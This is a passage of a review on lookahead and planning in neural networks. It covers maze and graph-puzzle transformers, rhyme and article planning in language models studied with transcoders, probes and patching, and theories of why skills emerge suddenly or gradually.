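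Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, used a different remedy. During training, they hid a random share of each path, from almost none to all of it, and had the network fill in the gaps. The network therefore had to predict steps both before and far ahead of the ones it could see. They compared this with ordinary next-token training, using networks of eight million parameters and 100,000 mazes of each size. Networks trained either way generated their test paths one token at a time.

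| Maze size | Next-token training, whole path right | Next-token training, single tokens right | Training with hidden steps, whole path right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 45.2% | 46.0% | 100% |
| 15×15 | 24.4% | 32.2% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 100% |
| 30×30 | 18.8% | 25.1% | 93.8% |

Accuracy here passes through intermediate levels between failure and success. Models trained on next-token prediction lose more than half their accuracy between 5×5 and 10×10 mazes, then decline slowly. Scoring each token separately gives almost the same curve, so strict scoring doesn't explain the decline. The compounding formula doesn't fit either, because errors are not independent, and a wrong turn near the start makes most of the later tokens wrong.

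Accuracy also rose gradually with network size. On 20×20 mazes, a network with three million parameters reached 85% when trained with hidden steps, and one with eight million reached 100%. With ordinary training, accuracy rose by only 43% in relative terms as the network grew from three million to 25 million parameters.

The training method mattered far more than the network's size. On a separate collection of 30×30 mazes, the eight-million-parameter network trained with hidden steps solved 85.5%. A 175-million-parameter network that Lehnert and colleagues had trained on next tokens solved 19.3%, or 70.2% when its training texts also included the steps of a search program solving each maze. In Nolte and colleagues' own experiments, the two methods used different arrangements of layers, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training. But they also tried next-token training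 with the hidden-step arrangement and it did worse, so they used the better arrangement for next-token training in the comparison.

One of their results is a reason not to read a jump in score as a jump in planning. The hidden-step network solved 40% of 30×30 mazes when the position of each token was encoded with lower-precision numbers, and 93.8% with higher precision. They found that the low-precision networks' failed routes through large mazes were generally correct but skipped some squares and repeated others.

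In the mazes in the table, only one route reaches the target without backtracking, and the network wrote nothing before the path. Its perfect scores on new 20×20 mazes are therefore good behavioural evidence that it worked out which branch to take before it reached the fork. Nolte and colleagues didn't examine their networks' activations, so they can't say how many steps ahead the networks looked.

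### One path length at a time

In Xu and colleagues' version of the star puzzle, the network answers with only the first node, which removes the Clever Hans cheat. Their small network still failed on puzzles that required four steps. Its eight layers were enough to trace four connections at one per layer, and versions with 16 or 32 layers did no better. When Xu and colleagues taught the small network to write out its steps and then gradually removed the written steps, it reached six steps on puzzles with two branches. The network can therefore represent deeper plans than it learns through ordinary training.

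The likely obstacle is that a partial plan doesn't improve the network's accuracy. In a four-step puzzle, a network that traces only two connections back from the target reaches the second node on the branch. The answer is the first node, so the network can still only guess among the branches. When every training puzzle has the same depth, the network gets a useful training signal only once the whole computation works.

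The training curves fit this explanation. Accuracy on new puzzles first rises to 1/*k*, as the network learns to name any neighbour of the centre. In successful runs, accuracy later jumps to nearly 100% as the loss on new puzzles drops sharply. Loss is a continuous measure, so the jump does not result from using accuracy as the score. In failed runs, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new puzzles rises, because the network is memorising its examples.

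To compare puzzles with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

In their main comparison, every model trained on the puzzle scored either at least 0.96 or at most 0.08. Models that received only instructions, without further training, behaved differently. These are the scores on puzzles with five branches:

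| Steps | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o, trained on that length | GPT-5.4, instructions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 6 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With instructions only, reliability declines over several path lengths. After training on a single length, GPT-4o is perfect or nearly perfect on paths of up to five steps, then drops to chance. Each GPT score comes from only 100 puzzles, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the columns differ by much more than that.

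The successes of trained models are also patchy. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, learned four-step puzzles with three, four, five and ten branches but not with two. GPT-4o learned five-step puzzles with two, three, five and ten branches but not with four. These gaps look more like the result of chance in individual training runs, as in the experiments on larger graphs, since a fixed limit on planning depth would not produce them. The recorded ceiling of five steps may therefore be partly due to chance, and more attempts at six might have succeeded.

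Size helped more with the number of branches than with the number of steps. Qwen 2.5-7B, with seven billion parameters, solved puzzles of at most three steps, the same limit as the 1.6-million-parameter network trained from scratch. But it solved three-step puzzles with ten branches, where the small network did not even learn to name a neighbour of the centre.

These findings seem to conflict with the almost perfect 20-step results of Saparov and colleagues, whose networks were also small. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to training data. Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard puzzles, and a longer path only requires repeating the computation that solves a shorter one, so a network can learn short paths first and then extend the method. If this explanation is right, lookahead should deepen step by step when the training data include puzzles of every depth, and appear all at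 once when they include only one depth. Researchers could check whether depth increases this way by saving copies of a network throughout training and testing each copy separately on each path length.

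## Language models of different sizes compared

Writing ordinary text requires planning over different distances. A model has to look one word ahead to write "an" before "accountant", but may have to look eight or ten words ahead to write a rhyming line. Developers release language models in families of several sizes, so researchers can give the same task to a model with one billion parameters and to another with thirty billion. The studies below examine only finished models, each from its own training run, so they can show at what size an ability is present but not how quickly it formed during training.

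### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence of lookahead in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected the model to improvise when they asked it to complete the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

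To see what the model computed, they used a transcoder. In each layer of a transformer, once the attention heads have moved information between tokens, a part called the MLP processes each token separately. The individual numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Like the sparse autoencoder in the maze experiments, a transcoder works with a long list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given token, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. In the simplest version, it converts the MLP's input *h* into a list of features *z*, and then *z* into an estimate of the MLP's output:

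*z* = *f*(*W*_enc · *h* + *b*_enc)

output ≈ *W*_dec · *z* + *b*_dec

Training determines the tables of weights *W* and the offsets *b*, and *f* sets negative values to zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They then trace which features activate which others, and change a feature's value to check whether the model's output responds as expected.

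In the carrot couplet, features for the sound of "it" at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both words there and activated a feature for "green", which changed the probabilities for the last word of the second line. The same edit at any other token had no effect.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, activating features for comparisons that helped produce "like". When the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, the "green" injection produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One of their examples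 for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, but it comes from one model whose size Anthropic has not published. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The rabbit couplet therefore shows that a model from late 2024 could plan this way, but not how often it did so or whether a smaller model would have done the same.

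### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen compared different sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They counted forward planning only when the planned word was at least two tokens ahead, to exclude ordinary next-word prediction. They analysed the internals of the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B), for which transcoders were available. They tested the 32B model only on its answers.

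Their simplest task has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 105 call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall for each article, which is how often a model writes that article when it is the correct one. Every model's recall of "a" was above 0.8. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". Recall of "an" rose smoothly through the middle sizes and passed 0.8 at 14B.

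Accuracy rose more steeply with model size on a second task. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is", because the next word is "1". The two smallest models failed on such cases, the 4B model scored slightly below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. The same family therefore shows a gradual onset on one task and a steep one on the other, although how steep is unclear without a model between 4B and 8B.

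The small models failed even though they could do the arithmetic. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the wrong one, these models still gave the right number and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they reached it, but the number didn't influence their choice of the verb before it. The 14B and 32B models, by contrast, tended to write "1" after a wrong "is", so that the number agreed with the verb.

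These sizes also depend on the kind of training. Base models have learned only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. The base models were slightly better at "an", but only the instruction-tuned models achieved high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, whereas the dog task involves mathematics, a focus of instruction tuning. If so, Qwen-3 models do not in general learn to plan for a verb at the 8B size.

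### Planning features in models that fail

For each description, Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features at the last token of the prompt, "is". A feature counted if it raised the probability of the planned word or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero in examples where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five in examples where it had failed. When "an" was correct, removing the features lowered its probability and amplifying them raised it sharply. Neither edit had much effect on examples calling for "a", the default. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

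Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models. These models often write the wrong article, but they already contain features that would produce the right one if they were more active. Hanna and Ameisen call such mechanisms "nascent". They then counted planning features on examples calling for "an":

| Models | Planning features when the model is right | Planning features when the model is wrong |
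| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Few | Few |
| 4B and 8B | Many | Far fewer |
| 14B | Many | Slightly fewer than when it is right |

From 4B to 14B, much of the improvement is in how reliably the models activate their plan representation. That representation seems to first appear somewhere between 1.7B and 4B, but this is less certain because there is only one model on each side of the boundary and transcoders can miss features.

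A simpler explanation is that a feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. This would involve no reasoning back from a goal. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while freezing all the others, so that the change could not pass through later features. The effects were much weaker, and amplification now did harm as often as it helped. In the intact model, the planning features must therefore act partly through other features, such as those that favour "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but it is hard to believe that it treats "is 1 dog left" that way.

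The ability did not carry over equally to other languages. In Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the noun that follows, recall of "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and the models had few planning features. Chinese uses a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the noun determines which one. Using ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced one sentence's planning features with another's. The share of replacements that changed the measure word to match rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with the common cases that matter most for prediction.

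### A new rhyme without a new run-up

The article tasks require a model to look only a word or two ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. Larger models usually did better, but not on every couplet. After "Whispers of winter kiss the thawing spring", the 8B model ended its line with "sing", the 14B model with "clung" and the 32B model with "sting".

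The transcoders revealed a different process in Qwen-3 models from the one in Claude. The Qwen-3 models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active and direct attention heads to the end of the first line, where the heads retrieve the sound to rhyme with. When the experimenters amplified these features near the start of the line, models larger than 0.6B rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the experimenters suppressed the features, fewer than one in five lines rhymed.

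The experimenters then tested the two parts of planning separately. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a rhyme from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rhyming rate. This result meets the condition for forward planning.

Backward planning would also require the model to adapt the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each model's original second line and from the one it wrote under steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished each line. If the steered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from there, but it did so about equally often from either line. Steering did change the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models it changed them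 more than random variation in sampling would, but these changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

A model that is still being steered may be able to find a rhyme for almost any line, in which case the test would miss a modest adaptation. The 8B and 14B models showed a slight trend in the right direction. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning over short phrases. In a few couplets by the 14B model, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". They activated such features while models continued children's stories, and looked for outputs that were coherent, contained the word and led up to it, as in "had a recurring dream". Even at 14B, only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions, but the proportion that adapted the context grew with model size. These phrases are two or three words long, so the models looked much less far ahead than Claude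 did with "rabbit".

### Rhyme information that most models do not use

Ma and Rui compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to find where in the text the models encode a planned rhyme. They trained linear probes on the activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word of the second line, about eight tokens later. At that distance, probes did far better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the signal is specific to verse.

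Each model's score is how much better a probe did at the line break than at the first word of the second line, at the layer where that difference was largest. In Gemma-3, the score rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every model up to 8B and clearly positive only in the largest. Scores were therefore higher at larger sizes in all three families, but they rose steadily only in Gemma-3. The method may slightly favour large models, because they have more layers and the maximum of more noisy differences tends to be higher.

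Hanna and Ameisen's objection that a probe may decode a future word the model has not planned also applies here. If the line break attends to the word before it and copies its sound, a probe could predict a likely rhyme even if the model has not chosen one and never uses the copied sound. Ma and Rui raise this possibility and test it with activation patching.

They wrote pairs of first lines that differ in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model continued the first version, they patched in one token's activations from the second and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the success rates for patching all layers at one token.

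| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
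| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. In all the other models, including some where the probe found a clear signal at the line break, the rhyme depended on activations at the last word of the first line. The results come from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, which is enough to distinguish 67% from numbers near zero but not to rank the other models precisely.

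Patching Gemma-3 27B one layer at a time showed that the rhyme depended on the last word in early layers. Around layer 30, that dependence fell sharply and the rhyme began to depend on the line break instead. Patching the line break worked best at layer 33, with a success rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff and trace it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching only the path from the last word through those heads to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% as often as replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

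Replacing the outputs of the heads also produced a jump, from almost no effect with one, two or three heads to a changed rhyme in 46% of samples with five. A head may well make a rhyme with "fear" more likely, but not likely enough to replace a rhyme with "fright", and a count of finished rhymes would then show no effect. The same could be true of the zeros in the table. A weak influence at the line break in Gemma-3 12B might shift the log odds of particular rhyming words without ever changing the word the model wrote.

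### Steering 23 models

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models from four families, from 1B to 32B, and reaches a more generous conclusion. For each of ten rhyme families (groups of words that rhyme with each other), the experimenters recorded a model's activations on 85 first lines. They computed a steering vector for changing one rhyme family into another as

*s* = 1.5 × (mean activation on lines with the new rhyme − mean activation on lines with the old rhyme)

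and added it to the activations at a single token in a single layer. In one couplet the first line ends with a bird's "wing", and the 9B model of the older Gemma-2 family continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two models, Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. These results agree with Ma and Rui's for the models that both studies tested, and add Gemma-2 9B as a second, smaller model that uses the line break.

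To look for backward planning, the experimenters removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the remaining fragment. If a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" in order to arrive at "trick", it should be unusually likely to complete the fragment with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. All 23 models completed the fragments with a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Fragments written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary fragments led to theirs. On most measures, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models higher than base ones.

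The researchers found a similar pattern in questions with one-word answers. When they steered the models from "elephant" towards "whale", all of them wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. They conclude that implicit planning exists in models with 1B parameters or more.

Steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning by itself, because it makes the rest of the network process "wing" as if it were "night", which is close to changing the prompt. A model that retrieves the rhyme sound only when it reaches the end of its line would switch rhymes too. The fragment test is better evidence because the fragment no longer contains the sound. But a second line usually shares a subject with the first, and a line about darkness may end in "night" without any plan to rhyme. The steered fragments only partly control for this. The first line stays the same, but lines ending in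 "-ight" may share themes as well as a sound, and the steering vector would encode both.

In Gemma-2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. Giving just those heads the activations they would have had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on word choice in four couplets. In Gemma-3 27B, the experimenters blocked all later attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed and planned well when either one was blocked, and failed only when both were. So although patching the line break can redirect this model's rhyme, the model can do without the line break, because the last word remains available as a second source even after the handoff.

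### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict concerns which token was tested. Ma and Rui's negative results for Qwen3 and Llama-3 apply to the line break. When they patched the last word instead, the rhyme changed in almost every model. A plan at the line break is more interesting because that token has no sound of its own, so any information there about a rhyme must have come from elsewhere. In Claude, that information included specific candidate words. Information at the last word may only represent the word the model has just read.

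The results line up more easily when sorted by what each test demands:

| Test | Models that pass |
| --- | --- |
| Changing activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | Nearly all, from 1B, though weakly in the smallest Qwen3 models |
| A fragment of the second line, on its own, leads to the intended rhyme more often than chance | All 23 that were tested, from 1B, with larger models scoring higher |
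| The model writes "an" when the coming noun requires it | Qwen-3 4B and 8B some of the time, 14B over 80% of the time |
| A second line written under steering makes the new rhyme easier to reach | No Qwen-3 model up to 14B, with a slight trend at 8B and 14B |
| Changing activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Gemma-2 9B, Gemma-3 27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Two disagreements remain, both about backward planning. In couplets, one study finds it in every model and the other finds almost none. The fragment test checks whether the words of a line carry any trace of the intended rhyme, and a slight trace is enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps the first line and the steering in place and measures whether the line's words add anything beyond these, which is harder to show. The interventions also differ, since Hanna and Ameisen edited only the rhyme features that their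 search rule found, and they estimate that it missed many.

The other disagreement is about articles. Hanna and Ameisen's 1.7B model always wrote "a", whereas steering shifted the articles of even smaller models. But the steering experiment began each prompt with two solved examples, one using "a" and one using "an", and kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. It also counted any shift in how often an article appeared, while recall counts only correct choices. An upcoming noun could easily influence a model's choice of article without overcoming its preference for "a". If so, the two studies describe one gradual rise, from a weak influence at 1B to a reliable one by 14B. However, the steering vector contains every average difference between questions about elephants and questions about whales, so some of the shift may have come from a separate representation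 of the article instead of from the noun.

### One model in one family

In Ma and Rui's Gemma-3 results, dependence on the line break rises from 0% at 12B to 67% at 27B. The results cover four sizes, with none between these two, so the rise could begin anywhere in that interval and could be steep or spread across it. Taken alone, the family still looks like a clear case of sudden onset with size.

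Results from other models make a general size threshold unlikely. Gemma-2 9B uses the line break, but the larger Gemma-3 12B doesn't. Llama-3 70B and Qwen3 32B don't use it either, although both are larger than Gemma-3 27B, which does. Each family could have its own threshold, much as arithmetic appeared at different sizes in GPT-3 and LaMDA, but that would explain little without knowing why the thresholds differ. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training sets Gemma-3 27B apart.

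One possible explanation is how the models tokenize punctuation. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the line break after it as a single token, while Gemma-3 splits them into two. That might make the line break a more convenient place to store a rhyme in Gemma models. Tokenization can't explain the difference between Gemma-3 12B and 27B, which split the text in the same way.

The difference could also be due to chance, because each size in these families comes from a single training run. Small networks trained repeatedly on the same puzzle can differ in whether they find the solution at all, so if Gemma-3 were trained again, the handoff might be missing from the 27B model or present in the 12B model. Other models rhyme well without a handoff through five heads, so training may do little to favor one, leaving more to chance. To distinguish a threshold from an accident, researchers would need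 several runs at the same size, or copies of the 27B model saved during training.

In the same experiment, the success rate of last-word patches rises much more evenly. In Qwen3, it climbs from 1% to 15%, 42%, 53%, 63% and 76% as size increases. No single step accounts for most of the gain, and the model sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Part of the rise reflects better rhyming, since a patch cannot redirect the rhyme of a model that doesn't rhyme. Still, a researcher who studied only the last word would report a gradual onset, even though the same models, prompts and scoring give a sudden one at Gemma-3's line break.

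The largest model whose internals any of these studies examined is Llama-3 70B, and the newest open models among them date from 2025. The closest evidence for a 2026 model comes from graph puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with its written reasoning switched off. These results show how many steps it can trace, but not how it traces them. Hanna and Ameisen expect planning to strengthen with scale, but they also suggest why training method might matter more than size. Next-token training puts little pressure on a model to prepare for later words. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own complete outputs, where earlier choices affect what follows, so looking ahead helps it more. The higher planning scores of instruction-tuned models are consistent with this idea, though instruction tuning also changes much else, including how well the models rhyme.

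## Theories of why skills form suddenly or gradually

The main theories of why networks learn a skill suddenly or gradually date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers developed them through experiments on modular arithmetic, strings of bits and repeated text, and later studies have confirmed some parts and revised others. The original experiments did not involve planning, so applying these theories to lookahead requires some inference.

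### Steady progress beneath a sudden score

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early, then much later and abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

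The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle:

1. For five whole numbers *k*, it converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching one for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five values of *k*.

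For 100 + 50 and *c* = 37, the angle is 113*w*, a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For any other answer, every cosine is below 1, so the total is lower.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at earlier points in training. Their restricted loss is computed from only the part of the output that uses those five frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Their excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with that part removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memory. During the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses stayed flat. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks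 the parameters, removed the memorised answers.

If lookahead forms in the same way, the network's plan representation should grow stronger for a long time before its play improves. Probes and patches could then detect the representation in copies of the network saved before its scores rise.

Such measures are better at explaining a jump than at forecasting one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues concede that they could not have predicted when the jump would come. Grokking also depends on the training conditions. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the networks learned the training pairs and the other pairs at the same time, although the loss on both still fell sharply.

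*Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism and a general one compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network loses a general solution it had learned. A network could presumably lose lookahead in the same way if a more efficient rule worked well enough, which is roughly what Taufeeque and colleagues suggest happened to their Sokoban network on medium levels.

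### Parts that are useful only together

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle where partial solutions do no better than chance. The input is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* particular ones. The network must learn which ones. With 50 values and three that matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding two of the three doesn't improve accuracy, because the third flips the answer half the time.

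Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved rapidly. In a million trials, no run succeeded almost at once, though some would have if training had been searching at random for the right set. How long a run took to succeed depended mainly on its starting parameters and very little on the random choice of examples. During the period without visible progress, the largest change in any parameter from its starting value grew steadily.

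They explain the delay with a simplified network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, each taken over its own section of the input. Let *w_i* be the weight on the one input that matters in section *i*. On average, training changes it at the rate

d*w_i*/d*t* = product of all the other *w_j*

so each part improves only as fast as the other parts allow. With three parts that all start at 0.1, the solution is *w* = 0.1/(1 − 0.1*t*), with time in arbitrary units.

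| Time | Each part | Product of the three parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

The product barely changes in the first five units of time and rises by 0.875 in the last one. Barak and colleagues proved that, for three or more parts and long inputs, this network's error rate stays above 49% for nearly all of its training time, compared with 50% for guessing.

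Lookahead plausibly has the same structure. A network has to represent a later move, work out what it would achieve and use the result to choose the present move. In Leela, the head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square would be useless if earlier layers had put nothing on the later square. If training can strengthen each part only once the others exist, lookahead should be absent for a long time and then appear quickly. This argument applies best to the first useful lookahead. Depth could still grow gradually afterwards in a game such as Sokoban, where levels need plans of many lengths and each extra square of planning is likely to solve a few more levels.

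### A sharp change early in language-model training

If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a text, a language model should predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this skill to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token onto the token after it. The second, called the induction head, uses those copies to find where the current token occurred before, and raises the probability of the token that followed it there.

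"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. For large models, that window is 1% to 2% of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve. Some predictions became worse, such as when the models gave a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" after two appearances of "Mrs Dursley".

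One-layer models never made this leap. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer models acquired the skill and deeper ones acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the need to combine two layers had caused the delay, at least in small models. For large models, they had only about 15 copies of each saved during training, and they suggest another possibility, that models learn to combine layers in general around this time. That could produce induction heads and several other multi-layer skills together, possibly including the first steps towards lookahead.

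Work from 2025 supports the idea that attention improves before the jump. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention patterns in small transformers improved while the loss was still flat, and that directly changing those patterns altered the length of the plateau. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times longer would delay it a hundredfold. This result concerns only copying, but if lookahead followed a similar law, plans that link distant tokens would form much later than plans for the next word or two.

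### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Sudden changes inside a network can also produce a gradual rise in its test score. Suppose a chess network learns ten tactical patterns, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook. It learns each pattern all at once, one every 10 million moves of training. On a test with equal numbers of puzzles for each pattern, its score would rise gradually over training.

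| Moves in training | Patterns learned | Score if each puzzle needs one pattern | Score if each puzzle needs two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 30 million | 3 | 30% | 7% |
| 50 million | 5 | 50% | 22% |
| 70 million | 7 | 70% | 47% |
| 90 million | 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 million | 10 | 100% | 100% |

When each puzzle requires one pattern, the score rises in even steps and looks gradual, although nothing inside the network changed gradually. When each puzzle requires two, the same ten events produce a curve that starts flat and then steepens.

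In the reverse case, a single plan representation strengthens smoothly while the test score jumps. Suppose a network initially favors a greedy move over the right one by 3.5 in log odds, and its plan shifts the log odds toward the right move by 1 every 10 million training moves. The right move's probability is 38% after 30 million moves and 62% after 40 million. Since the network plays whichever move is more probable, it fails the puzzle at 30 million moves and solves it at 40 million. On a test made up of such puzzles, its score would rise from 0 to 100% between those two points.

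Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built the first of these cases into a theory of why loss falls smoothly as networks grow. They assume that networks learn discrete skills, or quanta, which are either present or absent, and learn the most useful first. They also assume that the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency that follows a power law:

*p_k* ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

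A network that has learned the first *n* skills then has a loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to *n*^−α. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/*p_k*, the network learns about *S*^(1/(α+1)) skills in *S* training steps, and its excess loss falls as *S*^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, ten times as much training roughly halves the excess loss. Michaud and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 500 parity puzzles that occurred with different frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the total loss fell smoothly.

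The model predicts that different kinds of lookahead will have separate onsets, starting with the kind needed most often. A tactical pattern that matters in one position in a thousand should take ten times as much training to learn as one that matters in one in a hundred.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. When Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the parameters that mattered for predicting them, the group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

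Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, have since found groups of examples whose loss changes together in ways that the average conceals, which supports the idea of hidden jumps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent, when many build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from saved copies of language models that the models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which, if the training method adapts the size of its adjustments, the *n*th skill takes time proportional to *n* rather than to the faster-growing *n*^(α+1). Models would then learn rare kinds of lookahead sooner than their frequency suggests.

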